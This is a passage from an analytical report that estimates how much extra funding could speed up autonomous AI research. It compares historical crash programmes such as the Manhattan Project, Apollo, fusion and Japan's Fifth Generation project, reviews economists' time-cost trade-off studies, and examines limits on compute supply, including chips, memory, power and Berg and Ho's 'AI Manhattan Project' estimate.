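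Later experience is weak evidence that funding was not the only obstacle. ITER, an international experimental reactor in France, has received commitments of tens of billions of dollars, yet its start has slipped from 2016 to 2034. Its seven partners, each supplying parts, have had serious problems with manufacturing and coordination as well as the technology.

### State programmes for AI in the 1980s

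Japan's government spent roughly 54 billion yen (about $400 million) on its Fifth Generation project from 1982 to 1992. It wanted computers that reasoned by drawing logical inferences on many processors at once and that could eventually converse and give expert advice. Its engineers built the parallel machines and a programming language for them, but the machines had few users. Ordinary computers improved so quickly that the special hardware lost its advantage, and fast logical inference didn't produce the general intelligence promised in the project's early publicity.

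The US Strategic Computing Initiative, which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA ran from 1983 to 1993, cost about $1 billion. DARPA wanted to demonstrate three applications: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for planning naval battles. These applications needed better vision, speech and reasoning programs, which needed better computers, which in turn needed better chips. DARPA had in effect scheduled several inventions that all had to be ready at the same time. The vehicle could follow roads slowly but never became reliable across open country, and DARPA dropped it in the late 1980s. DARPA then focused the programme more on faster computers, where progress was easier to plan. The work on parallel computing and speech recognition outlasted the original goals.

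A much larger budget would probably not have saved either programme. If computing power per dollar doubled about every two years, ten times the money would have bought as much computing power as the original budget could have bought about six and a half years later. But the neural networks that revived AI around 2012 appeared roughly two decades after both programmes ended.

### The Genesis Mission

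The US government launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to speed up science with AI, in fields from nuclear engineering to biology. Autonomous AI research would be at most one of its products. *Genesis Mission highlights research advancements* reports that Darío Gil, the Department of Energy official who directs the mission, wants to double the productivity of American research and development (R&D) within a decade. It will be hard to tell whether he succeeds, because research productivity has no agreed unit and most of the about $1 trillion the United States spends on R&D each year is outside the mission.

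FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that 20 federal agencies have together committed more than $5 billion and have a list of 33 research challenges. Part of that money is for future years. Companies have promised another $2.5 billion, mostly as computing and access to AI models. Both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would provide at most $467.8 million for work related to the mission. In *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, Gil said that funding was limiting the mission's impact.

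The programme has had some success with its early deadlines. The executive order required a demonstration of the programme's shared computing platform by the middle of 2026 (FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*). The department showed one at a July summit, although FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* describes it as a pre-recorded video that played after several delays. The department also chose 278 research projects and allocated $250 million to them, an average of less than $1 million each, although the largest is to get $60 million over three years. In a later round, one team said it aimed to cut chip design from months to minutes (ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects*, 2026).

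So far the Genesis Mission has plans, partners and tools, about what one would expect after a year. These are inputs and don't show whether research has become faster. The mission looks more like the energy research of the 1970s than like the Manhattan Project or Apollo, because it has 33 challenges and its financial commitments are much smaller than either project's cost. Federal officials have nonetheless compared it with both, according to MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects*.

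### Why some programmes finished close to their dates

Budget size explains little of the difference in success between Apollo and federal energy research. From 1975 to 1980, energy research received an average of $7 billion a year in 2008 dollars, the same annual average as Apollo over its lifetime, but observers generally judge the energy research less successful. The Congressional Research Service points to differences in the goals and the customers. Apollo had to land people on the Moon and bring them back, and the government was the only customer. Energy research had to produce a variety of technologies that were clean and that private buyers would want, and these aims sometimes conflicted. When oil became cheap again, some of the resulting technologies lost their market.

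How much people knew at the start seems to matter more. Experts could explain why the bomb, the Moon landing, the genome project and the Covid vaccines should work before most of the money was spent. Nobody could do that for a general cure for cancer or for the machine intelligence sought in the 1980s. Fusion was in between, because stars show that it works but not that a power plant can do it at a reasonable price.

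This distinction was less clear at the time than it looks in hindsight. In 1939 Fermi saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb". During 1942, physicists' estimate of the material needed for a bomb doubled in about six months. The project's leaders still faced much less uncertainty than cancer researchers did in 1971, because they knew what they had to find out and how to find it out by experiment.

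In the faster programmes, money mostly saved time by removing the need to wait. It paid for several uranium and plutonium methods before anyone knew which was best, and for vaccine doses before anyone knew whether they would work. This approach deliberately accepts waste. A government that backs three methods when one would have been enough has tripled its spending to avoid trying them one at a time, which is a reason to expect low values of λ even in successful crash programmes. The approach also works only when people can list the plausible options. In 1971, the treatments that eventually helped against many cancers were not yet among the options anyone was considering.

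Money is also easier to use when a programme has a single bottleneck. For the bomb project it was nuclear material, and for the genome project it was the cost of reading DNA. ERDA, by contrast, divided the fusion problem into 21 elements, from controlling impurities to building materials that could survive in a reactor, and a shortfall in any of several could have delayed the whole programme. Apollo is an exception, since it had thousands of parts that all had to work, but NASA's engineers could specify most of what each part had to do and give the work to separate teams. Many well-defined problems may be easier to speed up than one that nobody knows how to define.

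### Famous successes and missing counterfactuals

The White House's *Science A New Golden Age* (2026) claims that Apollo and the Human Genome Project succeeded because the government organised research on a scale that no single institution could match. Apollo did need that scale, but other large programmes have failed, so famous successes alone can't show that scale was the reason they succeeded. The same report says that biomedical breakthroughs appear to have slowed since the 1990s despite massive increases in funding.

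Adding failures helps only a little, because people remember fusion and the war on cancer for how badly they disappointed. Programmes that finished two years late and did most of what they promised are rarely used as examples. Estimating how often funding gets a programme finished on time would require a list of every large programme that announced a budget and a deadline, compiled without knowing how each turned out. The cases here can suggest what to look for, but they are not enough to estimate a success rate.

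A simple comparison of well-funded and badly funded programmes will also exaggerate the effect of money, because governments tend to spend the most on projects that already look feasible. Bush held back from a full bomb programme until the British report gave him specific reasons to expect that a bomb could be built. Before Kennedy chose the Moon, he asked his advisers which space goals the United States had a chance of reaching before the Soviet Union. Technical readiness therefore led to both the funding and the success.

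No country ran the same programme twice with different budgets. The atomic bomb comes closest to having a control group, because several countries started from the same published physics. Britain did important theoretical work but couldn't afford a full programme during the war. Germany, where fission was discovered, never formed a coherent strategy and made little progress towards a bomb during the war. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949. The United States therefore very likely would not have had a bomb in 1945 on a small budget, but the comparison doesn't show whether spending half of the $2.2 billion would have delayed it by a month or by two years.

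### Which cases autonomous AI research resembles

The Human Genome Project is the most encouraging comparison for an AI company. Laboratories can run much of their AI research as parallel experiments, the price of computation keeps falling, and more compute has fairly reliably improved models. If building an autonomous AI research system now mostly requires larger training runs and more practice environments, extra money should help in roughly the way that more sequencing machines helped the genome project.

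But the genome had a known length, so biologists could count how much of it they had left to read. AI researchers can't measure their remaining work that way. In November 1941, American planners at least had a range to build for, because they had an estimate that a bomb would need between two and 100 kilograms of uranium-235. No accepted theory gives even a fifty-fold range for the compute a model would need to do research unaided, or shows that compute would be enough.

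Autonomous AI research is closest in its goal to the Fifth Generation project and Strategic Computing, which is a less encouraging comparison. Those programmes also assumed that better hardware and software would together produce intelligence by a certain date. But present systems have a much stronger record than those of 1985, and nothing in the 1980s programmes came close to the research work Claude already does at Anthropic. If the ability to work without human direction comes gradually with more training, the analogy with the 1980s is too pessimistic, but if it requires an idea nobody has had yet, more spending may help no more than it helped cancer research in the early 1970s. A reasonable guess is that the science is better understood than fusion was in 1976 and less well understood than the atomic bomb was at the end of 1942.

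None of these programmes had a product that could do much of the remaining research. Unlike an unfinished Saturn V, an unfinished AI researcher can write code and run experiments to help develop its successor. If this feedback is strong, progress could speed up late in the project in a way that one would not expect from the historical cases. Private AI companies also raise more money when their models improve, whereas fusion lost funding for reasons that had little to do with its progress.

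The starting points differ even more. Spending on uranium research rose from thousands of dollars to hundreds of millions a year, so the Manhattan Project shows the effect of starting a crash programme from almost nothing. AI companies are already spending heavily, and their inputs are growing several-fold a year. A closer parallel would be quadrupling Groves's budget in 1943, after he had ordered the plants and was waiting for contractors to build them. The extra money might have saved some time, perhaps by paying for spare plants or more repair workers, but surely much less than the first $2 billion saved.

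## Economists' estimates of what research money buys and what speed costs

Economists have tried to estimate what it costs to speed up ordinary projects, such as new aircraft and industrial products, but nobody can say what it would have cost to finish the atomic bomb a month sooner. Other economists have measured how much research an extra dollar of funding produces. Those measurements don't show how much time the money saves, because a funder can get more patents without getting any particular invention earlier.

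### The price of finishing sooner

Merton Peck and Frederic Scherer, economists who studied American weapons programmes, described the time–cost trade-off in a 1962 book. They drew a curve relating a development project's duration to its total cost. Along most of the curve, a shorter schedule costs more, and each further month saved costs more than the one before.

In *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, Scherer (2011) gives three reasons why faster research costs more. Teams in a hurry start later steps before the earlier ones have produced all their information, so they sometimes have to redo the later work. They try several approaches at once, although they may need only one. They also put more people on each task, and each additional person contributes less than the one before.

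At the slow end of the curve, speeding up a project saves money as well as time, because the project has to pay for its managers and buildings for as long as it runs. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the US Air Force's ballistic missile programme, insisted in the early 1960s that the quickest approach was always the cheapest. The fusion planners of 1976 also expected to save money by going faster, up to their fourth funding level.

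The curve describes total cost, whereas the Jones model describes effort at each moment. If spending is constant, total cost is the annual budget times the duration. At λ = 0.5, quadrupling the annual budget halves the duration, so the total cost doubles. In general, shortening the schedule by 1% raises the total cost by about (1/λ − 1)%. Economists call this percentage the elasticity of cost with respect to time, though they often omit its minus sign.

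Suppose this elasticity is 1.5, a value chosen only for illustration, and a five-year project costs $1 billion. Finishing in four and a half years then costs $1.17 billion. Finishing in two and a half years costs $2.8 billion and requires an annual budget 5.7 times as large. The first six months saved cost about $170 million, and the last six cost about $680 million. An elasticity of 1.5 corresponds to a λ of 0.4.

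### What parallel attempts cost

The cost of backing several approaches is the easiest of the three to calculate. Scherer retells a 1961 example from the economist Richard Nelson, in which an air force wants a new fighter. Each prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months to build and test, and has a 40% chance of being a good design. A good design takes another 20 months and $50 million to finish, while a poor one takes another 50 months and $100 million. The air force builds one or more prototypes at the same time, then finishes a good one if it has one.

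| Prototypes | Expected months | Expected cost | Cost per extra month saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.0 | $90.0 million | – |
| 2 | 50.8 | $88.0 million | Less than nothing |
| 3 | 46.5 | $90.8 million | $0.6 million |
| 4 | 43.9 | $96.5 million | $2.2 million |
| 5 | 42.3 | $103.9 million | $4.8 million |

(The figures for three or more prototypes, and the last column, follow from Nelson's probabilities.)

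The second prototype saves both time and money because it makes an expensive poor design less likely. After that, each additional month saved costs more than the last. The project takes at least 40 months however many prototypes are built, because some steps must be done in sequence.

Scherer points out that Nelson left out a cheaper and slower option. The air force could build one prototype, abandon it if the design is poor, and try again, up to three times. That costs $80.4 million on average and takes 65.7 months. With this option included, saving time again costs money.

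Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, worked out a more general case in which a research team has many candidate approaches, each with a 5% chance of success. The team needs to try about 60 for a 95% chance that at least one works. Trying all 60 at once costs about three times as much, on average, as spreading them evenly over 25 periods, because on the slower schedule the team can stop once an approach works.

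Three times the cost is a reasonable price for the time saved. On Scherer's assumptions, the slow schedule takes a little over eight periods on average, so a team that tries everything at once gets its answer about eight times sooner. If parallel attempts were the only source of waste, λ would be about two thirds. The extra cost rises with the certainty the team wants. Trying everything at once costs about 4.3 times as much as the slow schedule for a 99% chance of success, but only 1.4 times as much for a 50% chance.

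Those figures assume that a team learns nothing from a failed attempt that would help with the next one. If it does learn something, trying everything at once also means the lessons come too late to use, so speed costs more. This is probably usually the case in AI research, where people often choose an experiment because of how the last one failed. But teams working at the same time can share ideas and equipment, which makes parallel work cheaper.

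How fast a project should go depends on what the result is worth. Scherer's rule is to choose the completion date T that maximises

$$\int_T^H v(t)\,e^{-rt}\,dt - C(T)$$

where v(t) is the value of having the result at time t, r is the discount rate, H is how far ahead the funder looks, and C(T) is the cost of finishing by T. The funder should keep buying speed until one more month would cost as much as a month of having the result is worth. If a month is worth $1 million to Nelson's air force, it should build three prototypes.

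OpenAI and Anthropic compete closely and would profit enormously from an automated researcher, so they have probably already paid for the months that are cheapest to save. If so, more money from an outside funder would go toward saving the more expensive months.

### Trying to measure the trade-off

The curve is hard to measure because each real project happens only once. Peck and Scherer's evidence came from case studies of twelve weapons programmes, which on average cost about three times their original estimates and took about a third longer than planned. Those figures measure how wrong the forecasts were, but not what a faster schedule would have cost.

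In *The Time-Cost Trade-Off Function, Overlapping Stages, and the Timing Decision*, Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971) used managers' estimates of how the cost of each of 29 product innovations would have varied with the time taken. They calculated an elasticity from each curve. They also worked out which duration would have maximised expected profit and compared it with the actual one. This method holds the project fixed, as a measure of the price of speed must. But the managers had seen each project done at only one speed and had to guess what it would have cost at others.

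In *Time-Cost Tradeoffs* (1977), the economist David Teece did something similar for 20 projects that set up factories abroad using American technology. He found that speeding up a project raised its cost proportionally more if the project was large or used technology that nobody had yet commercialised. Building an autonomous AI research system is both large and new, so if the pattern carries over, hurrying it would be unusually expensive.

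Records of completed projects seem to show the opposite. R. Bruce Williamson reports a correlation of 0.57 between schedule overruns and cost overruns in weapons programmes. Lichtenberg (1988), in *IR&D Project Data and Theories of R&D Investment*, analysed a database of thousands of projects that American defence contractors ran outside their government contracts. Among basic research projects, those that lasted 1% longer used 1.27% more labour in total.

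Difficult projects take longer and also need more people, so duration and cost rise together even if hurrying any one project would be expensive. The finding therefore doesn't show that finishing sooner saves money. Lichtenberg's projects were also very small, with the typical one occupying about one professional for 1.4 years.

*Time compression (dis)economies* (Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida, 2018) challenges the usual curve more strongly. It estimates elasticities for 459 oil and gas investment projects from 1997 to 2010 and concludes that only 12% would have cost more if the firm had gone faster. On average, finishing a month sooner would have saved $6.3 million. The paper attributes this to inefficiency at most firms, which puts them on the part of the curve that Schriever had in mind. Firms with more experienced management did better.

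Most of these projects probably needed much less discovery than a new kind of AI system does, so they had less reason to pay for parallel attempts. Still, the result is a reason for caution about theoretical curves, which assume that managers already work efficiently. An AI laboratory that leaves chips idle or makes researchers wait for approvals could save time by fixing those problems, without spending more money.

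The evidence that overlapping stages raises costs is also weaker than the theory suggests. CNA, a research organisation that advises the US military, found no consistent relationship between overlap and cost growth in weapons programmes. In one comparison, programmes that planned very little overlap did worse than those that planned a lot. Overlap may add less cost than people think, or managers may mostly use it where they expect few surprises.

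### What extra public research money produces

Studies of public research funding face the same bias as comparisons of large programmes, since governments prefer to fund fields that already look promising.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funding rules create something closer to an experiment. Panels of scientists score grant applications, and the NIH ranks each application against others the same panel has judged. Each institute then funds applications roughly in order of rank until its money runs out. Two equally good applications can therefore get different funding decisions because they faced different competition, and some research areas get more money than others partly by luck.

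Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, used this luck to estimate the effect of funding. They traced grants to the later patents of private companies and found that an extra $10 million produced a net 2.3 more patents, or one for every $4.3 million. This is good evidence that the money caused the patents. But it doesn't show how much sooner a company got any of these patents, and some could be worth a thousand times as much as others.

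Vannevar Bush's Office of Scientific Research and Development signed more than 2,200 research contracts during the Second World War. NBER's *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs* (2020) puts their total value at roughly $7.4 billion in current dollars. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-started*, compared invention before and after the war across places and technologies that received different amounts of this money. Places that received more became centres of invention in the funded technologies, and the effects lasted until at least the 1970s.

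The Office chose what to fund based on military needs, not simply on which fields had the best peacetime prospects. But it also wanted the best laboratories, and some of these might have outperformed others even without the contracts. Comparing the same places before the war helps rule this out, though less convincingly than the NIH's near-lottery does.

In *Moonshot* (2023), Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley tried to separate the effect of NASA's space race spending from the advantages of places that were already growing. They used documents on Soviet space technology to identify American counties that had been inventing similar things before the race began. The rivalry with the Soviet Union brought these counties money for reasons that had little to do with local growth. Output, employment and investment rose in their space-related industries, but by about as much as one would expect from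 other kinds of government spending. These results describe local economies, and could have been much the same if the Moon landing had come years earlier or later.

Mansfield (1991), in *Academic research and industrial innovation*, asked companies in seven industries which of their new products and processes they could not have developed without substantial delay if there had been no academic research in the 15 years before the innovation. About a tenth of the products and processes qualified, and the research had typically come about seven years before the innovation. The survey shows that losing the research would have delayed some innovations, but it doesn't measure how long the delays would have been. Companies may also not know which academic work they depended on.

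### Harder ideas and fixed budgets

Extra money also tends to buy less progress over time, because ideas get harder to find. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, 2020) measures this using research productivity, which is the rate of progress in a field divided by the amount of research going into it. The paper calculates the amount of research by dividing spending by the pay of highly skilled workers, so that higher salaries alone don't count as more research.

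Their best-known case is the 18-fold rise in research effort behind the steady doubling of transistor numbers on computer chips. By their measure, research productivity in chips fell by almost 7% a year from 1971 to 2014, which halves it every ten years or so. For the US economy as a whole, they found a halving about every 13 years. (Chip makers also used some of their research to reduce power consumption and defects, which transistor counts miss, so the real decline in chips may have been slower.)

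With a fixed budget, progress in such a field keeps slowing. In the Jones model with λ = 1, holding research effort at its 1971 level would have produced about ten doublings of transistor numbers by 2014 instead of more than twenty. By then, each doubling would have taken almost eight years. Reaching the actual 2014 level would have taken about 250 years instead of 43.

That last figure depends heavily on λ. At λ = 0.5, it falls to a little under a century, because crowding would then account for much of the measured decline in productivity, and a team that never grows avoids that. A budget fixed in dollars would take longer in both cases, since researchers' pay rises. Deriving dates from Bloom and colleagues' estimates therefore requires an assumption about how much of the decline is due to crowding.

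### Using these numbers for AI research

The estimates from medical and wartime research are the least useful for predicting when autonomous AI research will arrive, because they measure patents and local jobs, which AI companies don't aim for. They do suggest that extra money increases the amount of research, though some of it may go to higher pay instead, especially when a funder wants to hire more specialists than exist.

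The fighter aircraft example applies better to some parts of AI research than others. Researchers can often test an idea on a small model and drop it within days if it fails, so backing many ideas at once may cost relatively little. The final training run is more like Nelson's prototypes, because each run is expensive and takes months, and a company can't afford to do many at once.

Chips are a closer match because their rate of progress can be measured and research effort grew for decades. But chip research took 43 years to grow as much as AI inputs would in about two and a half years at the 3.3-fold annual growth assumed earlier. Chip makers therefore had time to train people and reorganise as they expanded. An AI laboratory growing that fast would have much less time, and may gain less from each increase in inputs than the history of chip research would lead us to expect.

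Fast growth also changes the time–cost curve. At λ = 0.5, quadrupling the budget doubles the total cost if effort is otherwise constant. On the fast-growing path, quadrupling the budget saves 1.1 years out of five and raises the total spent before reaching the goal by only about 10%. The increase is small because the company finishes early and avoids the last year of the baseline, by far the most expensive one.

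So saving time may cost an AI company much less than the older studies suggest, although there is much less time to save. This assumes that the company can quadruple its spending from the first day without paying higher prices, which is unrealistic when chips and data centres are already hard to get.

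## How fast money becomes compute

A company that wants more compute has to wait for chips, buildings and electricity, and usually pays more if it wants them sooner. A single company can shorten the wait by renting existing chips, but the industry as a whole can't.

### What a running chip costs

Analysts count AI compute in H100-equivalents. One unit is the processing power of an H100, a chip that Nvidia began selling in 2022 and that performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation, uses a price of about $30,000 per H100.

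The chip also needs a server, network equipment, cooling and a building with a large electricity supply. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of New Carlisle, the site Amazon built for Anthropic, at $35 billion for roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents, or $50,000 each. The site has about 1.1 gigawatts (GW) of power capacity. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information.

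Chips also take time to install. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, needed about three months between delivery and first revenue in early 2025, but only weeks by the end of that year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If installation took three months, only about 16 million were running.

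### How long each stage takes

The wait depends on how much a company wants to buy. Epoch AI made these estimates in 2025:

| What the company has to do | Size of its compute investment | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
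| Get a chip factory upgraded | $30 billion | About 2 years |
| Get a new leading-edge chip factory built | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Some builders are much faster. Elon Musk's company xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years.

Epoch's best guess was that each tenfold increase in a laboratory's compute adds about a year to the wait. Investors prefer to see revenue from one expansion before paying for the next, so longer waits slow spending as well as delivery. On this reasoning, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035, whereas extrapolating OpenAI's spending trend at the time gave about 2030. The one-year estimate is loose, since the same analysis elsewhere gives eight months per tenfold increase, with four months also plausible.

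The slowdown hasn't yet appeared in the labs' spending. Epoch's forecast started from growth of about 2.2-fold a year at OpenAI. In 2026 the company committed to spending about $50 billion on compute, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

Anthropic has added compute slowly by funding new infrastructure and quickly by renting an existing data centre. In November 2025 it announced $50 billion of new computing infrastructure in the United States. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly that much in loans, about $35 billion for Google-designed chips and $15 billion for five data centres. The lenders release the chip money in about 16 stages as equipment arrives, and expect to have paid out about $24 billion by summer 2027, more than a year and a half after the announcement. Anthropic has also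 agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 was already built, so Anthropic could skip most of the wait, but the deal added little or nothing to the world's supply of compute.

### Memory, power and credit

An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, a stack of memory chips placed next to the processor to feed it data. Factories join the two in a step called advanced packaging. Memory and packaging, rather than the processors themselves, limited the output of AI chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. In July, the Federal Reserve (2026) described high-bandwidth memory as becoming a binding constraint as models grow. Samsung and SK Hynix make most of it, so a buyer who is short of memory has few other suppliers.

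*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) predicted that memory and packaging would limit growth in chip output to 1.65-fold a year through 2027, and that better chip designs would raise growth in total compute to about 2.25-fold a year. Its prediction of 18 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025 was close to Epoch's later estimate of 20 million. Dean expected processor factories to become the limit after 2027, slowing growth in chip output to about 1.25-fold a year. A new factory takes four or five years to build, so money committed to one now would add little chip output before 2031.

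In 2024 Epoch AI expected electricity to limit training runs before chip supply did, and estimated that a large new power supply would take three to five years to arrange. Developers have kept finding power since then. OpenAI's data centre capacity grew from 0.6 GW to 1.9 GW during 2025, and the capacity of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. But land with permits and a large grid connection is scarce. Anthropic is using several developers for its five new sites, so it can build on all of them at once without waiting for one company to find enough land and power.

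Sources disagree about whether credit is also scarce. Epoch concludes from Anthropic's loans that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit, since lenders committed the money largely before Anthropic's revenue jumped in 2026. The Information, introducing a panel with three companies that rent out chips, calls capital the main bottleneck. These companies pay for chips before renting them out, so they would probably notice tight credit early. The largest cloud companies may soon notice it too, because Epoch projected in June 2026 that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter.

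### How fast the stock of chips is growing

The 3.3-fold annual growth assumed in earlier examples is Epoch AI's estimate for the period since 2022, which includes the 2023 surge in chip buying set off by the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI estimates that growth in the computing power of chips sold each quarter has slowed from about sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives a similar figure, 2.6-fold, for growth in computing capacity over a recent year.

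If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total stock will eventually grow at that rate too. That rate is probably a better baseline for the industry than 3.3-fold. Using it raises the maximum time saved by a fourfold budget from 1.2 years to 1.5. For a goal five years away, with λ at 0.5, the saving rises from 1.1 years to 1.3.

The leading laboratories' compute has grown faster than this because they have taken a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and keep quadrupling their compute each year while the world's stock triples, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's total, and the industry would have to more than double its spending every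 year for that total to quadruple annually.

### The national-project estimate

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated what the US government could do if it pooled the country's AI compute and spent as heavily as it did on its famous crash programmes. The Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP, 0.4%, would be about $122 billion a year today. NASA's peak share during Apollo, 0.8%, would be about $244 billion. (The Moon programme alone took about half of NASA's share.)

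Their main calculation takes three years at the higher rate:

$$0.8 \times (1 + 1.3 + 1.3^2) \times \$244\text{ billion} \times 2.2\times10^{10} \times 8.64\times10^{6} \times 0.4 \times 2 \approx 1.2\times10^{29}\ \text{FLOP}$$

The 0.8 is the share of the money that goes to hardware. The terms in brackets are the three years of purchases, with chip performance per dollar improving by 30% a year. A dollar initially buys 2.2×10¹⁰ operations per second, and 100 days contain 8.64 million seconds. The chips run at 40% of their maximum speed, and the final factor of 2 comes from using 8-bit numbers, which H100s process twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The result is a training run about 300 times larger than the one for xAI's Grok 3, the largest known when Berg and Ho wrote. They estimate that the run would come about two years ahead of schedule.

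Berg and Ho's second calculation extrapolates Nvidia's sales. American buyers were already on course to spend about $230 billion a year on AI hardware, which would give them about 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. Berg and Ho convert this to a run of about 3×10²⁹ FLOP, although using the speed and number format from their first calculation would give 1.9×10²⁹. Their headline figure is 2×10²⁹.

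The two calculations agree, so the project would buy roughly the chips private companies were going to buy anyway. Most of the acceleration therefore comes from putting those chips under one organisation. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling alone would multiply the compute available to the largest project by four or five, which would put it about a year ahead of a trend of fourfold annual growth. Most of the remaining gain presumably comes from using nearly all the chips for one training run, which would leave very little for customers or other experiments.

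### Which assumptions matter most

Berg and Ho used a trend in which training compute was growing about fourfold a year. Starting from Grok 3 in early 2025, that trend reaches 1.2×10²⁹ FLOP in about March 2029. A project that reached that level by the end of 2027 would save about 15 months (or 20 months for their headline figure). On this trend, doubling the project's compute would save another six months. The table shows how different assumptions would change the 15-month estimate.

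| Assumption | Berg and Ho | Alternative | Change in time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cost per H100-equivalent, first year | $57,000 | $50,000, as at New Carlisle | 1 month more |
| Improvement in compute per dollar | 30% a year | None | 2–3 months less |
| Share of maximum speed achieved | 40% | 30% | 2–3 months less |
| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit | 6 months less |
| Length of the run | 100 days | 200 days | 3 months more |
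| Growth without the project | Fourfold a year | Fivefold a year | 7 months less |
| Last chips running | September 2027 | July 2028 | 9 months less |

The chip price has little effect on the estimate. The extra compute from a longer run is worth six months, but the result arrives more than three months later, so the net gain is less than three months.

The two assumptions about dates matter most. Epoch now estimates that training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four to six. Berg and Ho published in July 2025, so three full years of purchases would have ended in mid-2028, too late for a run that finishes in 2027. With both assumptions updated, the project saves no time. The chips already in use in 2025 would make up only a little of the shortfall, because they had cost about $99 billion and were less efficient than the ones the project would buy.

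Power is a separate problem. Berg and Ho calculate that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 GW, or about 270 watts each. OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 needed about 1,100 watts per H100-equivalent. Expected efficiency improvements explain part of the gap, but Berg and Ho also multiply the power by the 40% utilisation. That is probably a mistake, because a chip doing 40% of its maximum arithmetic still draws much more than 40% of its maximum power. Without this factor, their calculation gives 18.5 GW.

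No single site is likely to have that much power by 2028. The largest sites have about 1 GW, and if the maximum keeps doubling every ten months, it will be around 3 GW at the end of 2027. The project would therefore have to spread the run over many sites. In a 2024 analysis, Epoch considered this feasible if the connections between sites were fast enough.

Berg and Ho also mention that developers usually do trial runs before making a model much larger. These runs are part of the serial floor, and pooling chips would do little to shorten them.

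### What companies already spend

After their first-quarter results in 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital expenditure for the year. About three quarters of that, or $545 billion, is for AI by a rough industry split, and the rest is for ordinary cloud services, warehouses and other things. The AI share alone is more than twice the $244 billion a year that sounded like an emergency budget when Berg and Ho wrote.

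Other measures give different totals because they count different things. Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, estimates that AI-related investment within the United States was about 0.8% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, the same share as NASA's at the height of Apollo. Klein (2026), in *The Growth Impulse from the Data Center Boom*, puts all capital spending by the five largest cloud companies at about 2% of US GDP in the same quarter, but that figure includes sites abroad and spending unrelated to AI. Epoch expected worldwide AI capital spending to approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026.

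Private companies have thus already reached the spending level of the imagined national project, though without pooling their chips. Commitments to the government's actual programme, the Genesis Mission, total a little over $5 billion, about 2% of what the national project would spend in a year.

A new public programme of $244 billion a year would add about a quarter to worldwide AI spending. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, this would put the industry at most about three months ahead, even if every dollar bought additional chips at current prices and the programme grew along with private spending. Giving the same money to OpenAI would multiply its 2026 compute budget almost sixfold. If OpenAI's compute would otherwise quadruple every year, this could put the company up to 15 months ahead of where it would have been, but it would get many of those chips by outbidding other companies.

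### New chips or higher prices

For the first year or two, extra public money would mostly raise prices. Memory makers and packaging plants can't expand much faster than they already plan to, so a new buyer with a lot of money would get chips that someone else would have bought. The rental price of AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch thinks Anthropic and OpenAI were the most likely cause. If a fourfold budget raised prices by 30%, it would buy only about three times as many chips.

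The government could create new capacity by committing early to buy things that take years to build, such as memory plants, chip factories and power stations. Companies hesitate to build these because demand might collapse before they are finished. A guaranteed buyer would remove much of that risk. Private guarantees already work this way in Anthropic's financing. Lenders charge 5.75% interest on most of the debt that the chip company Broadcom has promised to back, and 8.5% on the part it has not. (Some of the difference is due to the order in which lenders get repaid.)

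Other public powers mainly change who gets the existing supply. The Defense Production Act lets the US government put its equipment orders ahead of other customers'. Berg and Ho suggest using it to get power equipment quickly, but that would delay the customers behind the government.

The case for building new capacity is much stronger when the goal is distant. If autonomous AI research is five years away, a two-year wait for chips loses only a little of the time saved. But a programme that started in January 2027 would have about 15 months before OpenAI's target date of March 2028. That is enough to redirect chips and perhaps finish data centres already under construction, but not to build a new chip factory.

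### How GATE represents the cost of speed

GATE includes the higher cost of fast investment in a single equation. Q is the world's stock of compute, H is how much compute a dollar buys at ordinary prices, and I_q is what the new chips would cost at those prices. The actual cost, I_Q, is

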